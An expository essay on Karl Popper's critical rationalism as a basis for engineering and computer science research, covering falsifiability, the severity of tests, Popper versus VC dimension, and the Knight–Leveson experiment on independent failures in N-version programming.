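# Critical rationalism as a basis for engineering and computer science research

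## What critical rationalism says about knowledge and testing

Critical rationalism is the philosophy of knowledge developed by Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who spent most of his career in London. On this view, experience never justifies a claim about the world. We can only criticise and test a claim, and keep it for as long as it survives criticism and testing. Popper first developed the idea for the natural sciences in a German book of 1934, published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He later extended it to politics and to argument in general. Many researchers in engineering and computing have since adopted a version of it, often simplified, as their account of what makes research scientific.

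According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the idea grew out of a contrast Popper noticed as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the older physics made very unlikely and which astronomers could check. The psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler seemed to fit whatever a patient did. Popper came to see this as a weakness, though their followers saw it as a strength, because a theory that fits every possible observation gives no reason to expect one thing over another.

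### The problem of induction

An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general rule. For example, someone who has seen many white swans might conclude that all swans are white. The conclusion may be false no matter how many white swans the person has seen. The problem of induction is whether anything can justify such an inference.

Popper begins his book's first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, by arguing that nothing can justify inferring a general rule from past cases. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. One could try to justify the inference by adding a premise, a "principle of induction", that observed regularities continue. Logic alone cannot establish this premise, because one can deny it without self-contradiction. If one supports it with experience instead (regularities have continued so far),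 that support is itself an inductive inference and needs a second principle, which needs a third, and so on without end. Immanuel Kant tried to escape this regress by holding that the principle is valid prior to all experience, but Popper did not think he had succeeded. Claiming only that the rule is probable does not help, because the statement that past cases make it probable also goes beyond those cases, and the regress starts again.

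Popper accepted the argument but denied that it mattered. He held that scientists can learn from experience without inductive inference. Many philosophers of science reject this claim.

### Why one failure counts for more than many passes

The other route depends on the fact that a report of a single case can contradict a general claim, even though no number of such reports can prove it.

Suppose H is the claim that, for every list of whole numbers, a sorting program returns the same numbers in ascending order. Testers run the program on 10,000 random lists and every result is right. This does not prove H, because they cannot try every list. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. Then someone enters the list 2, 1, 2 and gets back 1, 2, which shows that H is false.

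To derive a prediction from H, the tester also needed some auxiliary assumptions, which are whatever else has to be true for the prediction to follow. Here they include that the compiler translated the program faithfully, that the memory held its values, and that the test script passed the list on unaltered. Call these together A, and call the predicted output (1, 2, 2) O. The inference then runs:

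If H and A, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not both H and A.

This form of inference, called *modus tollens*, is deductive, so if the premises are true the conclusion must be true, and no principle of induction is needed. But the conclusion is only that H and A are not both true. The script may have removed repeated numbers before the program received them, in which case H may still be true. The Duhem–Quine problem is that a failed prediction shows that the claim or at least one of its auxiliary assumptions is false, but not which. Popper acknowledged this problem when he set out the inference. A single counterexample refutes a theory only if we already accept A, a condition that the popular version of his view leaves out.

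A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. H is falsifiable because it rules out the output 1, 2 for that list. Falsifiability is a logical property that doesn't depend on whether the claim has ever failed a test, so a true claim can be falsifiable. Popper's example of an unfalsifiable statement is "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather could contradict. A programmer can sometimes prove mathematically that the text of a program meets a specification. But how a particular machine will behave when it runs the program is an empirical question, and the proof applies to that behavior only under assumptions like those in A.

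### Accepting a failure is a decision

Refutation is the judgement, after a test, that a claim is false. Popper called it "falsification" and distinguished it from falsifiability, since the judgement needs more than logic. He thought researchers should count a theory as refuted only when they have more than a few stray reports: they must have found a reproducible effect, described it in a separate low-level hypothesis, and seen that hypothesis pass tests. In the sorting case, the tester would rerun the program on 2, 1, 2, try it on 5, 5 and on 7, 3, 7, and conjecture that it drops repeated numbers. If the conjecture holds up and the script is not at fault, the tester has good grounds for giving up H.

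Even the report that the program printed "1, 2" is open to question, because the terminal may have cut off the end of the line. Opening the output file would check this, but that check relies on the file viewer, which could also be tested. Popper saw no natural end to this. Testing stops when the people involved decide to accept a report that is easy to check and that they can agree on. Their observations may motivate the decision, but the report cannot be proved by them, "no more than by thumping the table", as Popper wrote. He compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which answers a question of fact under rules of procedure and has real consequences, but which a court may later quash. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they seem firm enough to carry the structure for now.

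For Popper, scientists decide whether to accept a particular report, about one output on one occasion, rather than voting on the theory itself. Whether the general claim survives then depends on its logical relation to that report and to the background knowledge they have accepted.

Popper wrote that doubts about the empirical character of observation reports rarely arise. In *Rethinking Critically Reflective Research Practice*, the systems theorist Werner Ulrich (2006) objects that researchers regularly dispute such reports in practice, often to good effect, as in the histories of the pesticide DDT and the Aswan High Dam. He seems right about practice. Ulrich also charges that Popper still needed a layer of observation free of all theory. That is hard to reconcile with Popper's image of science as a building on piles driven into a swamp, or with his insistence that every observation is already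 an interpretation.

### What a claim earns by surviving

Popper called a claim corroborated when it has passed tests. How well corroborated it is depends on how severe the tests have been so far, and the number it has passed is a poor guide. A severe test is one that the claim would very probably fail if it were false. People have seen vastly more black crows than they have made measurements of the electron's charge, yet Popper judged the physicist Robert Millikan's value for that charge better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black.

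If each of the 10,000 random lists held ten 32-bit numbers, the chance that any of them contained a repeated number was about one in ten thousand. A program that drops repeats would almost certainly have passed the whole run, so the run was almost useless as a test of how the program handles repeats. The single list 2, 1, 2 was a far better test, and had the program passed it, that one pass would have corroborated its handling of repeats more than another 10,000 random lists. Popper similarly observed that in science generally, further instances of a familiar kind add little corroboration, while success in a new field of application can add a lot.

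Popper argued that a claim's degree of corroboration is not the probability that it is true, and that claims open to stronger corroboration are less probable. For example, "the program sorts every list, and takes under a second for any list of a million numbers" cannot be more probable than "the program sorts every list", because it is true only if the shorter claim is also true. But the longer claim can fail in more ways, so it can undergo harder tests and come out of them better corroborated. Anyone who wanted only the most probable claims would do best to say as little as possible. Corroboration also summarises how a claim has fared according to the test reports accepted up to a certain date, and does not guarantee the result of the next run.

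### From one problem to the next

In his later work Popper condensed all this into a schema:

PS1 → TT → EE → PS2

PS1 is an initial problem situation, TT is a tentative theory that someone proposes as a solution, EE is the elimination of error by tests and criticism, and PS2 is the new problem situation that results. Inquiry starts from a problem, not from a store of observations. Popper remarked that if he were told merely to record what he was experiencing, he would hardly know how to obey. He also thought there was no logical method for getting from a problem to a theory. A good idea can come from anywhere, and logic begins to apply when someone tries to refute it.

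Cruise control in cars is an example. Drivers find it tiring to hold a steady speed with the pedal (PS1). An early idea was to clamp the throttle cable, on the theory that a constant throttle gives a constant speed (TT). This works on a flat road, but on a hill the car slows down on the way up and speeds up on the way down, so the theory is false for roads in general (EE). The engineers then have a new, better-defined problem: how to hold a speed while the load on the engine changes (PS2). Later systems solve it by measuring the car's speed and adjusting the throttle to correct it. They create a new problem, because a car that holds its speed is dangerous when the traffic ahead brakes. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, described his essays as variations on one simple thesis, "that we can learn from our mistakes", and here the engineers learned from the clamp's failure that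 drivers needed a constant speed, which a constant throttle doesn't provide.

### A criterion, some rules and an attitude

Some people who call themselves Popperians mean only that they accept Popper's logical criterion that a claim belongs to empirical science if it is falsifiable. Popper offered this criterion as a proposal for where to draw the line between empirical science and everything else, not as a fact he had discovered about science.

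The criterion is not enough, because a determined defender can protect any claim from any result. The maker of the sorting program could say that a proper "list" contains no repeated numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach raised this objection as soon as Popper published his view. Popper granted that logic allows such moves, and replied with working rules for researchers who want to learn something. The best known forbids ad hoc rescues, which are changes made only to save a claim from a failed test and that add nothing new to test. A new auxiliary assumption is welcome if it makes the whole system easier to refute. Whether a theory counts as empirical therefore depends partly on how its defenders respond to failed tests.

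The name "critical rationalism" properly refers to a general attitude to criticism, which is wider than the demand for falsifiability. Popper needed this wider attitude because he wanted to argue for his rules of method and for an open society over a dictatorship, and neither position is falsifiable. Outside science, he therefore asked only that a view be open to criticism. In the 1959 preface he equated the rational attitude with the critical one and wrote that "we ought to try as hard as we can to overthrow our solution". He admitted that few people manage this, but said that others will usually do it for them. DIIS's *Critical rationalism*, a short summary from a Danish research institute, quotes the motto "I may be wrong and you may be right" and treats separating theories from the people who hold them as a main purpose of the approach.

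Research can have one of these without the others. Reviewers who find a contradiction in a design document before anything is built are practising the critical attitude, though they have run no experiment. A team that publishes a falsifiable claim and then explains away every bad result satisfies the criterion but breaks the rules.

### Why Popper was not a positivist

Popper was not a positivist, though textbooks on research methods often list him as one. The mistake is understandable, because the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, worked in the same city on much the same questions and shared his admiration for physics. But he rejected their central claim, that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it. He argued that no experience can verify a law of nature, since a law covers unlimited cases, so the criterion they used to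 eliminate metaphysics would also eliminate natural science.

Popper's criterion divides meaningful statements into falsifiable and unfalsifiable ones, so it is not a test of meaning. He thought some unfalsifiable ideas had been of great use to science, such as atomism, which was pure speculation for most of its history. He also rejected the positivist hope of building science up from secure reports of experience, as his image of science built on a swamp shows. Ulrich believes that traces of that hope survive in Popper but still credits him with the decisive step away from it.

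### From science to engineering

Popper was thinking of natural science, although he allowed that technological applications, as well as experiments, can test a theory. His account fits engineering closely but not perfectly, because scientists try to understand the world while engineers try to change it, and their theories differ accordingly. In *Critical rationalism and engineering*, Staples (2014) finds three elements in the usual definitions of engineering: requirements, designs of artefacts, and theories for reasoning about how the artefacts will meet the requirements. A requirement is what an artefact must do, including its permitted side effects and conditions of use. An engineering theory is then a falsifiable claim that things built to a given design will meet given requirements under given conditions. H and the theory behind the throttle clamp were both claims of this sort.

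This changes what a failed prediction may lead to. When a planet strays from its calculated path, astronomers may doubt the theory, the telescope or the arithmetic, but they don't treat the planet as faulty. When a bridge sways more than its designers calculated, the fault may well lie in the bridge. If the builders used the wrong steel, the engineers can replace it and keep the theory. The engineers may also find that the theory was sound and the bridge was built as drawn, but the requirements left out the wind.

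## Stating a claim so that a test could refute it

The claim "this bridge will carry its traffic" leaves out the wind. If a gale brings the bridge down, its designers and their critics can argue for years about whether the gale counts. Mark Staples proposed a logical form with a place for such details in the 2014 part of *Critical rationalism and engineering*, published in the journal *Synthese*. In the 2015 part, *Critical rationalism and engineering: methodology*, he writes it as:

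[E(x, a); D(a)] ⊢ R(x, a)

Here a is an artefact and x is the state of the world, including that artefact. E(x, a) means that the stated environmental conditions hold, D(a) means that the artefact fits the design, and R(x, a) means that it meets the requirements. The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The claim is that in conditions E, anything built to design D meets requirements R.

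The form covers every x and every a, so a single bridge that satisfies D, stands in conditions E and fails to meet R contradicts the theory. A bridge made of the wrong steel does not contradict it, because D(a) is false. A bridge that falls in a hurricane does not contradict it either, if E includes only winds up to gale force.

R has to cover side effects. Staples's example is early cipher equipment that delivered its messages correctly but leaked stray electromagnetic signals, from which an eavesdropper could recover the original text. The leak refutes the theory if R requires messages to stay confidential, but not if R requires only that they arrive.

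Staples then splits the form in two by adding B, the artefact's behaviour:

[E(x, a); D(a)] ⊢ B(x, a)

[E(x, a); D(a)] ⊢ B(x, a) → R(x, a)

The upper line is a prediction of what the artefact will do, and the lower line is the claim that this behaviour satisfies the requirement. Separating them shows where the throttle clamp went wrong, because it behaved as predicted on every road but did not satisfy the requirement on hills. Engineers can also use a general theory, such as mechanics, to predict the behaviour of many artefacts, and then argue separately about what each one's users need.

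Popper wrote that "most formulae used in engineering" are known to be false, since many come from Newton's physics, which gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. Staples replies that such formulae are approximations with a limited scope, and that an engineer can include both the margin of error and the scope in the claim. For example, "Newton's mechanics gives the load on this crane's cable to within one per cent" may well be true. Staples seems right, provided that the engineer states these limits before the test rather than narrowing the claim after it has failed.

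### From a slogan to a claim

Research abstracts often contain sentences like "Our method improves reliability." Suppose the method is meant for web services that look up one database record for each user request, and it repeats a lookup when the database fails to respond. If someone tries it and reports that failures went up, the authors can answer that this person applied the method wrongly, that "reliability" meant something else, or that there would have been even more failures without it. A better statement of the claim would rule out each of these answers.

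The authors first need to say what the method is. Their service repeats a failed lookup up to three times, after pauses of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds, and this description lets anyone check whether a given service uses the method.

They then need a measure, so they count a request as failed if the user gets an error or waits more than two seconds. Without the time limit, a service could avoid every error by trying forever.

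A fair test of "improves" compares the service with and without the repeats, using the same recorded traffic and the same database interruptions. Otherwise, the effect of a week with light traffic or few interruptions could be mistaken for an improvement.

The conditions come from how the method works. The last repeat goes out 700 milliseconds after the first attempt, so it should reach a working database if the interruption lasted half a second or less. That is the predicted behaviour, B. To meet the requirement, the database must also answer within the 1.3 seconds that remain. Heavy traffic can prevent this, and the repeats themselves add to the traffic, so the authors set a limit of 500 requests a second. Finally they say how large an improvement they expect:

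> This claim applies to any web service that looks up one record per request and receives at most 500 requests a second. When database interruptions last half a second or less, retrying failed lookups up to three times, after pauses of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds, cuts failed requests by at least 90% compared with the same service handling the same traffic without retries.

If the service fails 1,000 requests without repeats and 300 with them, the result counts strongly against the claim. A result of 104 failures with repeats might be due to chance, and judging that takes statistics.

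*Theory building in software engineering* (2024) names the parts of such a claim. "Reliability" is a construct, an idea that nobody observes directly, and the count of failed requests is the variable used to measure it. A proposition links constructs ("repeating lookups improves reliability"), a hypothesis links variables, and the boundaries are the conditions under which the theory is supposed to hold. The slogan was a proposition with no variables or boundaries. Someone could still object that counting failed requests is a poor measure of reliability, but that argument is much more useful than one about what the authors meant.

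### "There is a case" and "you cannot"

The authors might retreat to the weaker claim that repeating lookups helps in some services. If a critic tried 50 services and it helped in none of them, that would not refute the claim, because it might help in the fifty-first. To refute it, the critic would have to show that repeating lookups helps in no service anywhere, at any time, and no finite search can show that. "Our method can improve reliability" usually amounts to the same claim.

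Popper called statements of this kind strictly existential. One success verifies them but no number of failures refutes them, which he noted is the reverse of universal statements. *Theory building in software engineering* wrongly reports that Popper considered "All swans are white" not strictly scientific because nobody can verify it definitively. He classed this universal statement as empirical because a black swan would contradict it.

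A claim that something exists can be refuted if it limits the search to cases that can all be checked. A company can refute "It helps in at least one of our company's 12 services" by trying all 12. A theory can also make such a claim easier to test by narrowing where to look. Popper's example was the element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium. The bare statement that it existed gave chemists little to test, and they searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

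Popper liked to phrase laws of nature as prohibitions, which he called their "technological form". *Putting Science to Work* (Miller, 2007), a lecture to engineering students by a former pupil of Popper's, quotes his examples. The law of conservation of energy becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine", on the model of the proverb "You can't carry water in a sieve." The reader can see at once that a working machine would refute the law. The old cabinetmaker to whom Popper was apprenticed in Vienna understood this. Popper's autobiography, *Unended Quest*, recalls that the man had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine and said of those who called it impossible that "once it's been made they'll talk different".

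Researchers can quickly check a claim of their own by restating it as something that cannot be done. A critic given "You cannot use our method without improving reliability" wouldn't know what to build. "You cannot build a service of this kind, run it under these conditions with these repeats, and still have more than a tenth of the failures" is clumsy, but a critic would know from it.

Miller draws a stronger conclusion, that engineers can learn from science what to avoid but almost never what to do. He argues that laws usually run from causes to effects, while an engineer knows the effect she wants and has to guess at a cause. Theory can then show that her guess will fail before she builds it. He admits exceptions, such as the law of the pendulum, from which a clockmaker can calculate the length that gives a desired period. Engineers size beams and choose resistors in much the same way,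 so the exceptions look more common than he allows. He is more persuasive when he says that technology shows by example what people can achieve. A working prototype verifies a "there is" statement, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the next thing built to the same design will work.

### Measuring how easily a claim could fail

Popper wanted to compare claims by how much they risk, and one of his methods was to compare the observations that would refute them. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" risks more than "all planets move in ellipses", because any orbit that refuted the second claim would also refute the first, and many other orbits would refute only the first. Similarly, promising to cut failures by at least 90% risks more than promising at least 50%. The method can't rank two claims unless everything that would refute one of them would also refute the other.

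His other method counts the observations needed to refute a theory. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations can refute it but some set of d + 1 can. The theory that all the data lie on one straight line has dimension 2, because two points can never refute it but three can.

Statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules fitted to some data will do on new data, has a similar count, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Suppose researchers plot every module of a large program by its length and how often programmers have changed it. They mark a module + if it has had a fault and − if it hasn't, and conjecture that some straight line, which they don't specify, separates the pluses from the minuses.

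Three modules that do not lie on one line can be marked in 2³ = 8 ways. In two of these all the marks agree, and in the other six one module differs from the other two. A straight line can cut any one corner off a triangle, so for each marking there is a line that fits. Three such modules therefore cannot refute the conjecture, and finding a line that separates them is no evidence for it. Learning theorists say that straight lines "shatter" these points.

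Straight lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, or of any four-sided figure whose corners all point outwards, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If three of the points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter, so for straight lines in a plane it is 3.

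The economists Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply the measure to theories of how people choose. They describe it as the largest sample size for which a theory is "never falsifiable", and motivate it with a model in which someone promoting a theory presents evidence to a sceptical user. Some samples of that size can still refute the theory, however. For example, if three modules lie in a row and are marked +, −, +, no straight line can separate the + modules from the − module.

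Popper's count also differs from the VC dimension here, because it depends on the smallest set of observations that could refute the theory, while the VC dimension depends on the largest set that could not, however the observations are marked. For straight lines in a plane, Popper's dimension is therefore 2 and the VC dimension is 3. If the researchers recorded ten measurements for each module and looked for a flat boundary in ten dimensions, the VC dimension would be 11 and Popper's would still be 2. Popper did not always apply his definition strictly. He gave "all planets move in ellipses" a dimension of 5, though three positions exactly on a straight line would refute it. Measurement error narrows the gap, since nobody can observe that three points are exactly on a line.

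The measures can also move in opposite directions. Popper thought that a claim becomes easier to refute when it covers more things. But when the domain of a class grows, its VC dimension can only stay the same or rise, because the larger domain may contain a larger set of points that the class shatters.

Popper treated the number of adjustable parameters in a theory as a guide to its falsifiability, with fewer being better, but this can mislead badly. For example, suppose a rule marks a number x with + where sin(bx) is positive and with − elsewhere. Rules of this form have only one adjustable parameter, b, yet for any n there is a set of n numbers for which every possible marking matches some value of b. Their VC dimension is therefore infinite.

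*On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (Schölkopf and a colleague, 2013) suggests that the two measures differ because they belong to different activities. Learning theory mostly concerns a learner who takes examples as they arrive from a fixed source, whereas Popper's scientist searches for cases that would refute her conjecture. If she has found a faulty module with 100 lines and 10 changes, and a sound one with 200 lines and 20 changes, she will look for a faulty one with 300 lines and 30 changes, because it would refute the conjecture. Unlike Popper's account, learning theory gives the passive learner a limit on future errors, which holds with a stated probability when the VC dimension is finite and new cases come independently from the same source.

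The claim about repeated lookups has nothing to adjust, so one clear failure counts against it. If the researchers had tried 40 sets of pauses and reported the one that did best, they would have been proposing a class of methods, and a good result would be much weaker evidence. Readers can't allow for this unless they know about the other sets.

### Checking a claim with the Falsification Assessment Form

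*Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed* (Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Falsification Assessment Form, which is designed to find this kind of hidden freedom. Its 11 items cover the wording of the hypothesis, data processing, the analysis, alternative explanations, and transparency measures such as registering a plan in advance. A user fills it in for one claim at a time and gets a list of possible problems, without a score. The form is meant for original quantitative studies in the behavioural, cognitive, social and health sciences, but most of the items also make sense for a software experiment.

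The claim about repeated lookups does well on item 3.3, which concerns what results would have led to the opposite conclusion. It does worse elsewhere:

| Item | What the user looks for | Problem in the claim about repeated lookups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Ambiguity in the hypothesis or its conditions | "Interruption" could mean that the database refuses a lookup at once or that it leaves the service waiting. If the service waits three seconds for each refusal, the repeats come too late. |
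| 2.1 | Undisclosed freedom in processing the data | The authors could leave out requests from automated crawlers, or the first ten minutes of each run, after seeing the results. |
| 3.4 | How the authors combined several analyses | If they replay five days of traffic and the claim holds on four, they have not said whether it passes. |
| 3.5 | Inaccurate assumptions that favour the claim | A statistical test might treat 1,000 failed requests as independent, when three interruptions caused them all. |
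| 4.1 | Other explanations for the result | If the service with repeats always runs second, the database may be faster simply because it already holds the records in memory. |

The researchers can deal with most of this before they run anything. They can restrict the claim to databases that immediately refuse lookups, settle the exclusions, require a pass on all five days, and alternate the order of the runs. If they then post the dated plan and scripts, others can check whether they followed the plan. Item 4.1 will always contain something, but Höfler and colleagues don't expect a single study to rule out every alternative.

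There is little evidence so far that the form works. Höfler and colleagues invited 112 individuals and 13 groups to comment on a draft. They received 19 replies, including eight complaints that it was too long or too complex, and shortened it in response. Five of them also used the form on a published claim that school bullying harms mental health, based on a survey of 95,545 Chinese students. They agreed on most of the yes-or-no items but differed on whether the hypothesis made a clear prediction, partly because they could not agree whether it was about causes. Such differences don't worry Höfler and colleagues much, because they want to use the form to find as many problems as possible. The form may be more useful to people planning a study, who can still change the wording, than to people judging a finished one.

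### Claims that nobody can test yet

A claim can be falsifiable even if no one can run the test today. If engineers claim that a repository will contain nuclear waste for 10,000 years, a leak within that time would refute the claim, but the people deciding whether to build the repository can't wait that long. They can test parts of the claim now, such as how fast the containers corrode, and must rely on argument for the rest.

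Other ideas, such as atomism for most of its history, don't rule out any observation. Maxwell (2005) reports in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* that Popper called some of them "metaphysical research programmes" and thought them "indispensable for science", though closer to myths or dreams than to scientific physics. On Popper's account, they can suggest problems and theories but don't affect which theories scientists accept.

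Maxwell, a philosopher of science, objects that untestable assumptions do affect which theories physicists accept. He argues that one can always assemble a theory from unrelated pieces that fits the data better than the accepted one, yet physicists ignore such theories. They are therefore assuming that the universe is not a patchwork. No experiment tests this assumption, and leaving it unstated protects it from criticism. Maxwell would make it an explicit part of physics, open to revision. Even someone who keeps Popper's boundary can write such assumptions down so that others can notice and criticise them.

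The blogger Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, defends claims of this kind about artificial intelligence. When people call a field unscientific, he writes, they may mean that nobody can test its theories, or that it contradicts established science, as perpetual motion machines do. He accepts that the idea that advanced AI could threaten human survival is unscientific in the first sense, because nobody can test it now. He says the same of forecasts of a war with China and the theory of nuclear deterrence, which people sensibly take into account anyway. He objects that critics show the idea is untestable and then dismiss it as if it were magic.

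Masley is right that these are different charges. He also attacks what he calls "pop-falsificationism", the belief that a theory is scientific only if a single experiment could prove it wrong. He argues that Newton's first law would fail that standard, because a physicist who saw an object change speed for no apparent reason would sensibly suspect an unknown force. This argument works against the popular version but not against Popper, who acknowledged the Duhem–Quine problem and would have asked whether the supposed force led to any new test.

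Testability also has more degrees than Masley's argument implies. No observation could refute "Advanced AI could threaten human survival", just as none could refute the claim that a method can improve reliability. "An AI system will cause a disaster of a stated size by 2040" could be refuted, but not before 2040. A claim about what a particular system will do in a specified test could be refuted this week, but applying the result to the question of human survival requires further assumptions, which critics can then examine. Masley does not suggest that meeting his weaker standard is much of an achievement, and he notes that many incorrect economic theories were also consistent with established science.

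## Designing a severe test: the independence assumption in redundant software

Researchers can still choose a weak test for a falsifiable claim, just as the 10,000 random lists were a weak test of the sorting program that drops repeated numbers. To design a better test, they need to know what makes a test severe, and philosophers have given more than one answer.

### What makes a test severe

For Popper, a test is severe when the claim leads us to expect a result that we would not otherwise expect. In 1963 he gave a formula for this, which Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, thinks captures how people test ideas in everyday life:

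S = [p(e|h,b) − p(e|b)] / [p(e|h,b) + p(e|b)]

Here h is the claim, e is the result it predicts, and b is the background knowledge the tester takes for granted. The term p(e|h,b) is the probability of the result if the claim is true, and p(e|b) is its probability on the background knowledge alone. S is 0 when the claim makes no difference to the probability, and close to 1 when the result is almost impossible on the background knowledge alone.

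Suppose the claim implies the result, so that p(e|h,b) is 1. If the result had a probability of 0.9 anyway, then S = 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If its probability was only 0.1, then S = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The claim passes in both cases, but the first result corroborates it very little.

*Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences* (Kuipers, 1999) also gives Popper's longer formula for the degree of corroboration. It differs only in that the first term of the denominator is multiplied by the probability that h is false. Popper held that universal laws have a probability of zero, so for them this factor is 1 and the two formulas are identical. Kuipers notes that several philosophers reject Popper's arguments that the probability is zero.

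Popper wrote that such a number measures corroboration only if the result comes from "sincere efforts to overthrow" the claim, and that nobody can formalise sincerity. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, thinks this leaves corroboration much too weak. She argues that in practice Popper asked only that the claim fit the result and that existing rivals not predict that result. A theory that nobody has thought of yet might also predict it, and the first theory in a new field has no rivals at all. A claim can therefore be the "best tested" one available even though hardly anyone has looked for its faults.

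Mayo's own requirement has two parts, which she still uses in *Severe Testing* (2025). The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. Sincerity is not enough, because a sincere tester may use a method that cannot detect the error.

One of her examples shows that the same data can be a severe test of one claim and hardly any test of another. A plant discharges warm water, and 100 readings average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150 or lower, the average would have been below 152 over 97% of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. The claim that it is above 153, which would be an emergency for the ecosystem, has not, because even if the true mean were exactly 153, the readings would have averaged more than 152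 about 84% of the time.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo leaves out something Popper cared about, the riskiness of the prediction. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts it on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to pick three days out of thirty, so most people would find the second theory's success far more impressive, but Mayo's two conditions don't require a claim to be specific. The objection has some force, but a researcher can satisfy both sides by stating a specific claim and then testing it as Mayo requires.

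### Programs that are supposed to fail separately

An aircraft can carry spare computers in case one breaks, but spares don't protect against a mistake in the program, because every computer running the program repeats the mistake. N-version programming is one proposed remedy. Working separately, N people or teams each write the program from the same specification. All N versions then run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority's output.

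Redundancy is attractive because independent failures rarely coincide. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, any given two fail together on one input in a million, and a majority fails on about three in a million. Engineers already relied on related schemes in the 1980s. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

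But people who never meet can still find the same things difficult. Suppose that programs fail only on the hardest 1% of inputs, and that each fails on a random tenth of those. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000, but two of them fail together on one input in 10,000, 100 times as often as independence implies.

The computer scientists John Knight and Leveson suspected something similar and tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They first needed a claim that an experiment could refute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, had written that independent work would assure "a low probability" of similar errors, without saying how low. Statistical independence is a much more specific claim, because it allows the expected number of joint failures to be calculated from each program's failure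 rate. Some practitioners also assumed it when they calculated reliability.

Twenty-seven students wrote the programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with one another.

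Several details of the design reduced the risk of wrongly rejecting or wrongly supporting the independence assumption. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to keep unclear instructions from causing programs to fail together. They supplied a standard function for comparing real numbers so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests. A common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program, making the accepted programs look more independent than they were.

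They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They estimated that a million such unusual events would correspond to about twenty years of operation. The oracle was a 28th program, which they called the gold program and which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

### Expected and observed joint failures

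The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right.

Two of the versions show how the test works. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936, or 0.3. But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on.

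For all 27 versions together, call the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇. Under independence, the probabilities that no version fails on a given input, that exactly one does, and that more than one does are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) = 0.981165

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)] = 0.018708

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁ = 0.000127

Each term in the second line swaps one version's chance of succeeding for its chance of failing. Multiplying by a million gives the expected counts, and the published failure data give the observed ones:

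| Inputs on which | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| no version failed | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| exactly one version failed | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| two or more versions failed | 127 | 1,255 |

*Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on software engineering data from The Shape of Code, recalculates the figure and also gets 127. Because the failures bunched together, more inputs than expected had no failures, and ten times as many as expected had several. The gap is wider for three or more simultaneous failures. Independent programs with these failure rates would fail that way on about one input in two million, but these programs did so on 704 inputs out of one million. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

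Some variation around 127 would be normal. With a million inputs and a probability of 0.000127, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.000127 × 0.999873), or about 11.3, so a count anywhere from 105 to 149 would have been unremarkable. The statistic z is the distance between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations:

z = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100

Knight and Leveson report a z value of 100.51. The failure counts they published give 100.2, but either value is far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. In Mayo's terms, the claim that these programs do not fail independently has passed a very severe test, because independent programs would practically never have failed together so often.

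Blaming the oracle does not save the independence assumption. If the gold program gave a wrong answer, all the correct programs would seem to fail together. But no more than eight versions ever disagreed with it on the same input, so at least 19 agreed with it every time. If the gold program was wrong, those 19 versions all gave the same wrong answer, and their failures were not independent either. The students' shared teachers can't explain the result, because a preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities.

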